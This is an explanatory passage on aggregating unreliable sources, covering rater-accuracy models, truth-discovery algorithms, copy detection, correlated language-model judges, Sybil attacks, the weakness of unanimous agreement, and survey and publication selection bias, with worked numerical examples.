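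In one of Dawid and Skene's examples, five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale, working from a standard form. One of them rated every patient three times. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, fitted a Bayesian version of the model to the same ratings. The results left almost no doubt about which category 40 of the patients belonged to. Another patient had a 60% chance of being in category 2 and a 40% chance of being in category 1. All five anaesthetists seemed fairly accurate, and their most common mistakes were off by one point.

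Category 4 was the most probable category for only one of the 45 patients, so the model learns how the anaesthetists rate such patients mostly from seven ratings. With so little data, the original version of the loop often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1. If an anaesthetist's table has a zero for rating a category 4 patient as a 2, a single 2 from that anaesthetist rules out category 4, whatever ratings the others give. Pullin and colleagues avoid this by adding the equivalent of eight imaginary ratings to each row of each table, 60% of them correct.

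A second example in the same paper shows why each source needs a table, not just one score. Five dentists checked dental X-rays for decay. For 789 teeth, only the fifth dentist reported decay. In the fitted model, the first four dentists are very accurate on healthy teeth and less accurate on decayed ones, while the fifth is much more accurate on decayed teeth than on healthy ones.

The loop can also settle on a poor solution. Each round makes the observed answers more probable under the model, and the loop stops when no small change would improve the fit, even though a quite different set of tables might fit better. The result therefore depends on the starting guess. Parisi and colleagues compared two starting points, a majority vote and a vote weighted by their covariance-based ranking, using 33 classification programs on 17 real datasets. The weighted start did at least as well on every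 dataset and avoided very poor results on some.

Fu and colleagues avoid the loop by solving the equations for three sources at a time. They use the results to label training data for other programs. For example, an analyst might find interviews with Bernie Sanders in television news by combining a face-recognition program with a search for his name in the captions. On benchmark tasks, their method was on average 170 times faster than earlier ones, and its labels were as good or better.

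Such a panel can include language models as labelers or consist entirely of them. Independence is doubtful in an all-model panel because the models have probably learned from much of the same text. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time, but a shared misconception makes all three wrong on 10% of the questions. Even if their other errors are independent, the three-source equations would give an accuracy of 90% for each model.

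Differences in difficulty can inflate the estimates in the same way. If half the questions are so easy that everyone gets them right, and half so hard that everyone guesses, each source is right 75% of the time but the equations give 85%. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, therefore model each item's difficulty, how well it separates good raters from poor ones, and how easy it is to guess. Copying can distort the estimates even more. Under Parisi and colleagues' formulas, three sources that always repeat one another and are right no more often than chance can outweigh eighteen independent sources that are each right 70% of the time.

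### Conflicting claims on the web

Websites can give many different answers to the same question, and most sites cover only a few of the questions. Computer scientists call the problem of working out which claims are true "truth discovery". In *Towards Veracity Challenge in Big Data*, Gao, Li and colleagues give the example of online bookshops that listed different authors for *Rapid Contextual Design*. Barnes & Noble listed Karen Holtzblatt, Jessamyn Wendell and Shelley Wood, Powell's listed only Holtzblatt, and Mellon's only Wendell.

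TruthFinder, an early method for this problem, starts by trusting every site equally and then alternates between two formulas. The confidence *s* in a claim *f* depends on the trust *t* in each site *w* that makes it, and the trust in a site is the average confidence in its claims:

$$s(f)=1-\prod_{w\text{ claims }f}\bigl(1-t(w)\bigr)\qquad t(w)=\text{average of }s(f)\text{ over the claims of }w$$

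If two sites with a trust of 0.9 make the same claim, its confidence is 0.99. The reasoning is that different sites seldom make the same mistake by accident, so a claim several sites share is probably true. But twenty sites with a trust of 0.1 also give a claim a confidence of 0.88. The formula leaves out the sites that contradict the claim, so two incompatible author lists can both score above 0.9. The scores are therefore not probabilities, though they may be good enough for ranking.

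CRH, a framework published in 2014, can handle numbers and categories together. It looks for the set of answers and source weights that make the total weighted distance between the answers and the sources' claims as small as possible:

$$\min\sum_k w_k\sum_i d\bigl(v_i^{*},\,v_i^{(k)}\bigr)$$

Here *w*<sub>k</sub> is the weight of source *k*, *v*<sub>i</sub>* is the estimated answer to question *i*, and *d* measures how far the source's claim is from that answer. The calculation alternates between two steps. It first holds the weights fixed and picks the best answers, using a weighted vote for categories and a weighted average for numbers (with squared distance). It then holds those answers fixed and gives more weight to the sources closest to them.

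The weights need a constraint, or the calculation could reduce the weighted total just by shrinking them. Under one convenient constraint, each weight equals minus the natural logarithm of the source's share of the total error. If three sources account for 10%, 30% and 60% of the error, their weights are 2.3, 1.2 and 0.5, so the best source outweighs the other two combined.

Many sites make only one or two claims, so a perfect record may just be luck. CATD, a later method, calculates a range of plausible error rates for each source and uses the highest. Its formula gives a source with 100 claims about 15 times as much weight as one with two claims and the same average error. Another method, FaitCrowd, estimates each person's expertise separately for each topic. Gao and colleagues report both methods' error rates on questions at ten difficulty levels, three of which appear here.

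| Difficulty | Majority vote | CATD | FaitCrowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 3.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Level 5 | 6.7% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| Level 10 | 52.3% | 20.5% | 11.4% |

The gains are largest on the hardest questions, where the majority is wrong more than half the time. This is likely because people who do well on the easier questions get more weight on the harder ones, which helps only if their skill carries over.

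However, Berti-Équille finds in the 2018 encyclopedia chapter *Truth Discovery* that no method consistently outperforms the others. Most were designed for settings with many honest, reliable sources, and most have relatively low precision when the majority of sources are unreliable. Berti-Équille also points out that a source can earn a high score by answering only easy questions.

Comparisons of these methods are shaky because they rely on small answer keys. In *From Appearance to Essence*, Fang, Sheng and colleagues (2017) tested twelve methods on artificial data with a complete answer key, then hid part of the key. They could not rank all twelve correctly until the key covered about 60% of the questions. The key covers 7.9% of the questions in a widely used dataset of book authors, and 0.07% in one of biographies. A small key might still separate a good method from a terrible one, since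 ranking all twelve correctly is a strict test, but a published lead of a point or two on a key that small is weak evidence.

### A world with every answer reversed

The three-source calculation used the positive square root of 0.64, but the negative root fits equally well. Strengths of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.45 have the same pairwise products as the positive strengths. With these negative strengths, A is right 10% of the time, B 20% and C 27.5%, and the true answer to every question is the opposite of the one inferred before. Both sets of strengths give the reports the same probability, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 however many questions the sources answer.

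The methods for yes-or-no questions avoid this problem by assuming that the sources are mostly better than chance. Fu and colleagues require sources to be better than chance on average, while Parisi and colleagues suggest assuming that most of them are. Bayesian versions build the assumption into the prior. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a page in the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, recommends a prior that favours better-than-chance annotators over random or adversarial ones.

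These priors are stronger than they look, because they apply separately to every row of every source's table and the effects multiply. Pullin and colleagues describe theirs, the eight imaginary ratings, as a weakly held belief. Before any data are considered, it favours the ordinary world over the reversed one by about two million to one for A, B and C, and the prior that Stan suggests does so by more than 10<sup>15</sup> to one.

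For anaesthetists rating patients, odds like these seem reasonable. They are much harder to justify if one cause, such as a popular myth or an organised campaign, could push all the sources below chance together. Under these priors, each source is bad independently of the others, so three bad sources are very unlikely. A reasoner who sees a 5% chance that a common cause has reversed all three should hold odds of about 19 to 1 against this, however many questions the sources have answered.

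### When the majority is wrong

Most sources can be wrong about a particular question even if they are better than chance overall. Gao and colleagues show a poll that asked which of 16, 25, 36 and 49 is the sum of two smaller square numbers. Half the respondents chose 16, and 30% chose the right answer, 25 (9 + 16). Weighting respondents by their estimated reliability can help if they have answered other questions, but with a single question there is no record from which to estimate it.

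In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method that needs only one question. Each person answers it and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the group predicted.

A standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Suppose 65% of people say "yes". Those who say "yes" predict on average that 80% will agree with them. Those who say "no" tend to know that Philadelphia is a common mistake, and predict that 71% will say "yes". The average prediction for "yes" is about 77%, higher than the actual 65%. "No" gets 35% of the answers, more than the predicted 23%, so the method picks "no", which is correct.

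This works because people are unsure which answer is true. Suppose 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% would say yes if it were not. Anyone who knows both figures but is unsure of the answer should predict something between them. The share who actually say yes will therefore be below the average prediction if Philadelphia is not the capital, and above it if it is.

The method can therefore work even when the majority is wrong, but it requires each answer to be more common when it is true than when it is false. It also requires people to know roughly how common the answers would be in each case, and this second condition can easily fail. If 10% of people think that the Moon landings were faked, and everyone predicts that only 5% think so, the surprisingly popular answer is that they were faked.

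The method is also easy to manipulate. Suppose 20% of respondents want to promote a false answer, and everyone else correctly predicts that 20% will give it. If those 20% all predict that nobody will, the average prediction drops to 16%, and the false answer wins because it is more common than predicted. The method also works only where the reasoner can ask the sources for predictions, which rules out most documents and datasets.

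### What a few known answers add

A short test with known answers does not measure accuracy very precisely. If a source gets 16 out of 20 right, the best estimate of its accuracy is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. With 80 out of 100 it runs from 71% to 87%, and with 800 out of 1,000 from 77% to 82%. Twenty questions can't reliably show which of two sources is better unless the difference is very large.

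The same 20 questions are excellent evidence against the reversed world. A source that is right 80% of the time is 4<sup>12</sup>, or about 17 million, times more likely to get 16 right and 4 wrong than a source that is right 20% of the time. Testing one source can also rule out the reversed world for the others. If A is better than chance, and B and C each agree with A more than half the time, then B and C are better than chance too, assuming their errors are independent.

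Agreement between sources can then make the estimate more precise than the short test alone allows, since the sources may have answered thousands of questions outside the test. In *On Scalability and Robustness Limitations of Real and Asymptotic Confidence Bounds*, Wang, Kaplan and colleagues work out error bars for this kind of estimate, using the example of residents who report litter in a park. The variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of things the sources report on, so quadrupling that number halves the error.

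A simple formula for the error bars on these reliability estimates works well when there are many sources, because together they identify the true answers almost perfectly. The formula is inaccurate with only a few, and the correct calculation quickly becomes impractical as sources are added. The simulations that tested the error bars used only sources that were right at least half the time. The error bars cover only chance variation, so they would be just as narrow if the sources shared a misconception.

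The questions with known answers also have to resemble the ones the source will be used to answer. A source may do well on a test of famous facts and still do poorly on obscure ones. The test is much less useful if the source can tell which questions are part of it.

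## Check whether agreeing sources are independent

The agreement method assumes that sources make their errors independently, and a single copier is enough to ruin its results. Suppose source A is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and B on 80%, and a third source, C, copies every answer from B. A then agrees with B, and therefore with C, on 74% of questions, while B and C always agree. The average products are 0.48, 0.48 and 1, which gives estimated strengths of

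$$a_A=\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times0.48}{1}}=0.48\qquad a_B=a_C=\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times1}{0.48}}=1$$

These correspond to estimated accuracies of 74% for A and 100% for B and C, so A, the best source, now ranks last. Asking more questions would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

A and B disagree on 26% of questions, and A is right on about 69% of those. A reasoner who knew about the copying would therefore choose A's answer with about 69% confidence. The agreement method picks B's answer every time and treats it as certain. A reasoner who knew the true accuracies but overlooked the copying would still choose B's answer, because they would weigh a factor of 9 for A against 4 × 4 = 16 for B and C, giving A's answer a probability of only 36%.

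### What correlated sources are worth

Sources can also make the same errors without copying, for example because they learned from the same textbook or use the same brand of instrument. The correlation of their errors, *c*, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the sources always err together by the same amount. Suppose *n* sources have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation. The variance of their average is then

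$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)c\bigr)$$

With independent sources it would be σ² divided by the number of sources. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that would do as well:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

Ten thermometers with *c* = 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones. That correlation would arise if half the variance of each thermometer's error came from a calibration fault they all share. Adding thermometers from the same batch hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*c*, which here is 2. Even with *c* = 0.1, a hundred sources are worth about nine. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, also found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

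Developers often have several language models vote on whether an answer is good, but the votes may not be independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes carried as much information as 2.18 independent votes. The first five models' votes were already equivalent to 1.96. Each model was right about 68% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with 68% accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

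Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators, who often disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible answers. But hard questions cannot be the main explanation for the results. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, after allowing for how much humans disagreed on each question. The panel's actual accuracy was 72.0%, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. On four datasets, neither Dawid and Skene's loop nor a vote weighted by accuracy recovered more than 11% of the lost accuracy.

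More accurate models can make even more similar mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, on choosing the better of two responses. Their average accuracy was 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

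The effective number measures how much averaging reduces error, but it is a poor predictor of how often a majority vote will be right. When Hossain and colleagues combined eleven stronger and weaker models, the effective number rose to 3.8, but the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models. A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labeling products in online shops, were together equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Someone choosing a panel should therefore test its accuracy directly, and use the effective number to decide how confident to be in its verdict.

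Measuring *c* requires an answer key, since two accurate sources often agree even if their errors are unrelated. Without a key, a reasoner can still look for signs that one source copied another.

### How to detect copying

In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) detect copying by looking for shared mistakes. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two independent sources will often both be right but seldom make the same mistake.

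For a test on online bookshops, Dong and colleagues assumed that an independent shop lists a book's authors correctly 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of 100 equally likely wrong lists. They also assumed that a copier takes 80% of its entries from the other shop. The table shows how much each entry would then change the odds that one shop copied from the other.

| Entry for the same book | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Likelihood ratio for copying |
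|---|---|---|---|
| Same correct list | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
| Same wrong list | 0.04% | 16% | 400 |
| Different lists | 36% | 7.2% | 0.2 |

One shared mistake is as strong as about 33 shared correct answers, and it outweighs three disagreements.

The ratio of 400 for a shared mistake assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over 100 possibilities. On a yes-or-no question there is only one way to be wrong, and the ratio falls to 4.2. It can also be low on questions with many possible answers if one wrong answer is especially tempting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This can happen without copying, but it does similar damage. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Dong and colleagues extend their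 method to allow for some wrong answers being more common than others.

A reasoner needs to know which answers are wrong to find the copiers, but it can't find the wrong answers without knowing who copied. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with five sources that list where five database researchers work. Only source 1 is right about all five. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, though source 5 changed one entry.

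| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
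| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote gives the wrong answers for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy. Dong and colleagues' algorithm first estimates the probability of copying between each pair of sources, without assuming that any answer is true. The probability is 87% for sources 1 and 2, because they share three answers, and 99% for each pair among sources 3, 4 and 5. The algorithm then takes another vote, in which answers that were probably copied count for less, and gets everyone right except Carey. Since the answers that sources 1 and 2 share now appear to be true, the probability of copying between them drops to 18%, while it stays high for the other three. A fuller version, which also gives more weight to accurate sources, gets Carey right.

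A source suspected of copying keeps part of its vote because it may have found some answers itself. Suppose three sources give the same answer, each pair has a 40% chance of dependence, and a copier copies 80% of its answers. The first source counts as one vote. The second counts as 0.68, the probability that it did not copy this answer from the first (1 − 0.4 × 0.8). The third counts as 0.68 squared, or 0.46, because it could have copied from either of the other two. Together the three count as about 2.1 votes.

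Shared mistakes do not show who copied whom. A source that copies only part of its data may be much more or much less accurate on that part than on the rest. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) uses such a difference as evidence that a source is a partial copier.

The bookshop test covered 877 shops and 1,263 computer-science books. Dong and colleagues checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A majority vote got 71% of the author lists right. Weighting the shops by accuracy raised this to 79%, discounting copies instead raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. They also found 508 pairs of shops with probable copying between them, but they couldn't use the book covers to confirm the copying.

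*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that the method has trouble detecting sources that copy from a very accurate original, because they share few mistakes. If both shops in the table's calculation were right 99% of the time, a shared correct answer would raise the odds of copying by less than 1%.

### Signs of a common origin

Shared details that the facts do not dictate are also good evidence of a common origin. Two honest reporters at a fire may both write that it started at 3 a.m., but they are unlikely to do so in the same 20-word sentence. A shared typing error or odd rounding is similarly good evidence. Paraphrasing removes these clues, so different wording is only weak evidence of independence.

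Timing can also help show whether sources are independent. If a dozen sites publish a claim within minutes of each other, they may all have received the same press release, though a public event can produce the same burst. If one site repeatedly makes the same changes to an entry soon after another does, that is stronger evidence of copying. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* describes methods that use such updates, as well as records of who follows and reposts whom on Twitter.

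Shared ownership or funding gives sources a reason to make the same false claim, even if their staff never speak to each other. Someone reading an AI system's summary may never learn about such a connection. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a system that combines search results can present evidence from an interested source as if it were independent. The paper adds that an interested source is not necessarily wrong. However, a second outlet with the same interest does little to confirm its claim.

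Often the most useful check is to trace each report to its original source. If three weather archives all list 22 °C for Paris on 15 April 2026, they probably took the figure from one sensor. Their agreement is good evidence that the sensor recorded 22 °C, but it adds almost no evidence that the air was that warm. A reading from a separate sensor, such as one at Le Bourget, would be more useful than ten more archives.

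### One actor posing as many

Someone can make a claim look well supported by inventing sources that agree with it. Douceur named this tactic in *The Sybil Attack*, a study of peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files for one another. A computer might give copies of a file to three unfamiliar computers in case one of them loses it. If the three are really one machine using three names, all the copies can disappear at once.

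Douceur considers how a computer could check that the strangers are separate participants without a central authority to identify them. It could set each one a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power, but a machine ten times as powerful as the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. The computer also has to test all of them at the same moment, since otherwise one machine can solve the puzzles one after another and acquire any number of names. Accepted members could vouch for newcomers instead, but an attacker who controls enough accepted names to meet the vouching requirement can use them to admit as many more as they want.

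Douceur concludes that such attacks are always possible in practice unless a trusted authority certifies identities. On the web, the organisations that allocate domain names and network addresses partly fill that role, but one person can register many domains, so ten domain names are weak evidence of ten publishers. A long public record or a staff of named people is harder to fake, although an attacker with enough money can buy an old site or hire staff.

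Copy detection stops only careless attackers. Dong and colleagues simulated attackers trying to change one answer against 25 other sources, five of them independent. Even 1,000 attackers failed if they all copied everything from the same false source. But six were enough when each copied only half of its answers and chose the rest at random, which made them look independent. Four were enough when they copied 80% of their answers from a source that was right about everything except the targeted answer.

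A reasoner can limit the damage by estimating the chance that one actor is behind the whole group. If there is a 5% chance that someone would have created all these sites to push the claim even if it were false, their combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 20. This is the same 1/*e* limit that applies to a single source, and it holds however many sites there are. A language model that gives a claim more credence each time it appears has no such limit.

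### When everyone agrees

Complete agreement can be weaker evidence than partial agreement. Suppose each witness in a police line-up identifies a guilty suspect with probability 0.8 and an innocent one with probability 0.2. The witnesses are independent, except that there is a 1% chance of something going wrong that makes everyone pick the suspect, such as the suspect being the only person in handcuffs. If all *n* witnesses pick the suspect, the likelihood ratio for guilt is

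$$\frac{0.99\times0.8^{n}+0.01}{0.99\times0.2^{n}+0.01}$$

| Witnesses, all in agreement | Likelihood ratio if nothing can go wrong | Likelihood ratio with a 1% chance of failure | Chance that the procedure failed, if guilt was 50% likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.9 | 2% |
| 2 | 16 | 13 | 3% |
| 4 | 256 | 36 | 5% |
| 10 | about 1 million | 12 | 16% |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 2.1 | 64% |

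The evidence is strongest with four witnesses. Beyond that, at least one witness would probably have failed to identify even a guilty suspect, so a failed procedure becomes a better explanation for the agreement as the number of witnesses grows. Agreement among twenty witnesses is weaker evidence than an identification by one.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analysed this effect and applied it to line-ups, using error rates from an experiment. Witnesses picked the culprit 52% of the time. When the culprit was absent, 80% picked someone, which gives an innocent suspect in a line-up of six about a 13% chance of being picked. Gunn and colleagues assumed that a biased line-up would lead 90% of witnesses to pick the suspect, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the initial probability of guilt is 50%, that probability peaks at three unanimous witnesses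 and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

Gunn and colleagues also apply the model to the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court that tried most capital cases with 23 judges. According to the Talmud, it acquitted a defendant whom all the judges found guilty. Gunn and colleagues use modern estimates of jury errors, in which a juror votes to convict 75% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones. They add a 1% chance of a biased trial in which each judge votes to convict with probability 0.95. With a 50% prior, the probability of guilt is about 59% after a unanimous vote to convict, 79% after 22 votes out of 23 and over 99% after 20. The Talmud itself explains the rule by saying that the court had to delay sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. The statistical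 justification is therefore a modern interpretation, and its numbers depend on a rate of bias that nobody has measured.

The same problem arises in cryptography, which often requires checking that a large number is prime. Each round of a standard test wrongly accepts a non-prime at most one time in four, so 64 rounds should reduce the chance of error to 1 in 2<sup>128</sup>. But a stray memory error can change the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at about 1 in 4 trillion over a month for a computer without error-correcting memory. That is more than 2<sup>80</sup> times the supposed error rate. Error-correcting memory reduces this risk, but further rounds of the test do not.

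In the line-up model, unanimity never becomes evidence of innocence, because the likelihood ratio falls towards 1 but not below it. It could fall below 1 if the procedure were more likely to fail when the suspect is innocent. It could also start rising again if witnesses in a failed procedure were still slightly more likely to identify a guilty suspect than an innocent one. Enough witnesses would then settle the question, though it would take many more of them.

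A single dissenting witness can therefore make the others more convincing. If a failed procedure always produces complete agreement, nine identifications out of ten rule out failure and have a likelihood ratio of 65,536, compared with 12 for ten out of ten. If a failed procedure instead gives each witness a 95% chance of picking the suspect, the ratios are about 85 for nine identifications and 19 for ten. Dissent is much less reassuring if someone may be staging the evidence, because a forger who knows that unanimity looks suspicious can add a dissenter.

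### When dependence does no harm

It can seem wrong to penalise several sources for following one good original. Philosophers have debated the related question of whether a non-expert should give an opinion more weight because more experts hold it. Alvin Goldman argued that extra believers add no weight if their beliefs are not independent of the first believer's. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption.

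The likelihood ratio shows when a follower adds something. Once A has made a claim, B's repetition of it multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{P(B\text{ repeats it}\mid A\text{ made it, and it is true})}{P(B\text{ repeats it}\mid A\text{ made it, and it is false})}$$

If B repeats everything A publishes, she will repeat a story whether it is true or false, so her repetition adds no evidence. But suppose B is an editor who checks A's stories and publishes 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. Her decision to publish a story triples the odds that it is true, even though all her stories come from A. Barnett reaches a compatible conclusion in *Belief Dependence* by asking whether the agreement was predictable. If it was certain in advance that twenty thinkers would agree, their shared belief counts only as much as one of their beliefs alone.

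Blindly copying a good source does little harm to the answer, provided nobody counts the copies as extra evidence. If the original is right 95% of the time, so are five perfect copies. One report from the original multiplies the odds in favor of its answer by 19. A reasoner who treats the five copies as independent multiplies the odds by 19<sup>5</sup>, or about 2.5 million, and becomes almost certain of an answer that is wrong one time in 20. The copies would also outvote two independent sources, each as accurate as the original, even though those two together are better evidence.

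## Find out how the data were selected

Accurate reports from independent sources can still mislead if the reports that reach the reasoner differ from those that don't. Selection is any process that lets only some data reach the reasoner, and it can turn random noise into systematic bias. For example, the thermometer's readings scatter around a true 18 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C. If only the readings above 18 °C arrive, they average 19.6 °C, and a thousand more readings selected the same way will not bring that average closer to 18 °C.

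### Who answers

People who answer a survey may differ from people who don't. The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the resulting error, meaning the average among those who answered minus the average in the whole population:

$$\text{error}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma$$

Here *f* is the share of the population that answered, σ is the standard deviation of the answer across the whole population, and ρ is the correlation between whether a person answers and the answer they give or would have given. ρ is positive if people whose answers would be high are more likely to answer.

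To derive the formula, let *R* be 1 for people who answered and 0 for everyone else, and let *G* be each person's answer. The average among those who answered is the population average of *R* times *G*, divided by *f*. Subtracting the population average of *G* leaves the covariance of *R* and *G*, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is the square root of *f*(1 − *f*). Dividing that by *f* gives the middle term. The formula holds however the data were collected, provided the recorded answers are true.

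In a random sample, ρ is rarely exactly zero, but its typical size is only about one divided by the square root of the population size, or about 0.00006 for the 255 million adults in the United States.

In the spring of 2021, about 250,000 Americans a week told the Delphi–Facebook survey whether they had been vaccinated against COVID-19. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared the answers with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's count of first doses. By May the survey's estimate was 17 percentage points too high.

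With 250,000 answers from 255 million adults, the middle term of Meng's formula is about 32. If 60% of adults had really had a first dose, σ is 0.49. The correlation needed to produce the error is then

$$\rho=\frac{0.17}{32\times0.49}\approx0.011$$

Allowing for the weights that the survey gave to different respondents lowers this to about 0.009.

A random sample of *n* people has a typical error of σ divided by the square root of *n*. Setting that equal to 17 points gives an effective sample size of (0.49/0.17)², or about 8. Bradley and colleagues likewise put the survey's effective sample size below 10 in April 2021. The table compares this survey with two others, using the same calculation.

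| Survey | Answers per round | Error in May 2021 | Usual margin of error | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 | 17 points | ±0.2 points | 8 people |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 | 14 points | ±0.7 points | 12 people |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 | 4.2 points | ±3 points | 140 people |

A correlation of 0.011 sounds negligible, but it can't be much larger when only one adult in a thousand answers. Even if every single respondent had been vaccinated, it would have been only 0.026. The response rates give a better sense of the problem. To turn 60% into 77%, about 13 in every 10,000 vaccinated adults must have answered, compared with 6 in every 10,000 unvaccinated adults. (This assumes that everyone told the truth. Any false answers are also part of the 17 points.)

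Doubling both response rates would have left the estimate at 77%. A much smaller survey of the same kind would have been just as biased, but its wider margin of error would have discouraged anyone from trusting it to the nearest percentage point.

Axios–Ipsos did better mainly because of how it found its respondents. Ipsos recruits people by post from a list of home addresses and gives a tablet and internet access to those who have neither. The survey's 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Facebook recruited only from its active users, and its weights corrected for age and gender but not for education or race. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of the Ipsos data by age and gender alone, the estimate was 2 points too high. Delphi–Facebook's estimate at about the same time was 11 points too high. The Census Bureau weighted its survey by education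 and race, but its estimate was still 14 points off.

Axios–Ipsos's small size did not make it accurate, though. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online polls, and two also missed the CDC figure. The CDC figure has errors too, but even if it was off by 5%, the Delphi–Facebook error would have been between 14 and 20 points.

The Delphi–Facebook survey's organisers had advised caution about its point estimates and intended it mainly for comparisons between places, groups and dates. A constant bias would cancel out of such comparisons, but this bias was not constant. Both large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. In March their rankings of the states had little in common with the CDC's, though they agreed much better by May.

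The same formula may help explain why so many people were overconfident about the 2016 US presidential election. From a large academic survey, Meng estimated a correlation of −0.005 between answering and intending to vote for Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would understate his support by about 2.5 points. A random sample of about 400 people would be as accurate.

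Very high coverage does help. Meng began this work when an agency asked whether to trust a 5% survey sample or an administrative dataset covering 80% of the population. Suppose the large dataset covers 80.8% of vaccinated people and 78.8% of unvaccinated people. Its estimate of the vaccination rate will be only 0.6 points too high, which is good enough for most purposes. In a town of 1,000 adults, a 5% random sample would be 50 people and would typically be off by about 7 points, so the large dataset is better. For the whole United States, a 5% random sample would be nearly 13 million people and would be far more accurate than the large dataset, provided they all responded.

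### What gets reported

Scientific results go through a similar filter when researchers or journals publish only some of them. Suppose many laboratories test a treatment that does nothing, and each measures its result in standard errors, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. The results will scatter around zero. If only those more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, a common threshold for statistical significance, appear in print, one trial in 40 will be published, and the published results will average 2.3 standard errors above zero.

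Combining the published trials makes the evidence more misleading. Ten of them at that average have a combined result 7.4 standard errors above zero, which chance would produce less than once in a trillion if those ten were the only trials. But 400 trials of a useless treatment would produce about ten such results, so a reader who learns that 400 took place has no reason to think the treatment works.

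The filter also exaggerates real effects. The table shows the results that would be published for treatments of different strengths, all measured in standard errors of a single trial.

| True effect | Share of trials published | Average published result | Published results between 1.96 and 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.3 | 80% |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 | 66% |
| 2 | 52% | 2.8 | 46% |
| 3 | 85% | 3.3 | 22% |

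A useless treatment and one with a true effect of 1 have almost the same published average, so the average is a poor guide to whether a treatment works. The last column is more useful, because if most of the published results only just pass the threshold, the treatment probably has little or no effect.

Published results can be a biased selection even if no one intends it. A researcher may never write up a dull result, and an editor may prefer a striking one. The same arithmetic applies if a company deliberately hides its failed trials.

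A reasoner can also filter evidence after receiving it. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (Compte, 2023) studies agents who ignore weak evidence because their memory and attention are limited. On most questions this does little harm and even helps, since weak evidence is mostly noise. It misleads them when the evidence for a theory is strong but rare and the evidence against it is weak but common.

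Compte's example is the belief, not uncommon among maternity nurses, that more babies arrive at full moon. A busy night under a full moon is memorable, while a quiet one hardly seems to count as evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of all nights are busy and the lunar theory predicts that 10% of full-moon nights are. A busy full-moon night then doubles the odds on the theory, and a quiet one multiplies them by 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95.

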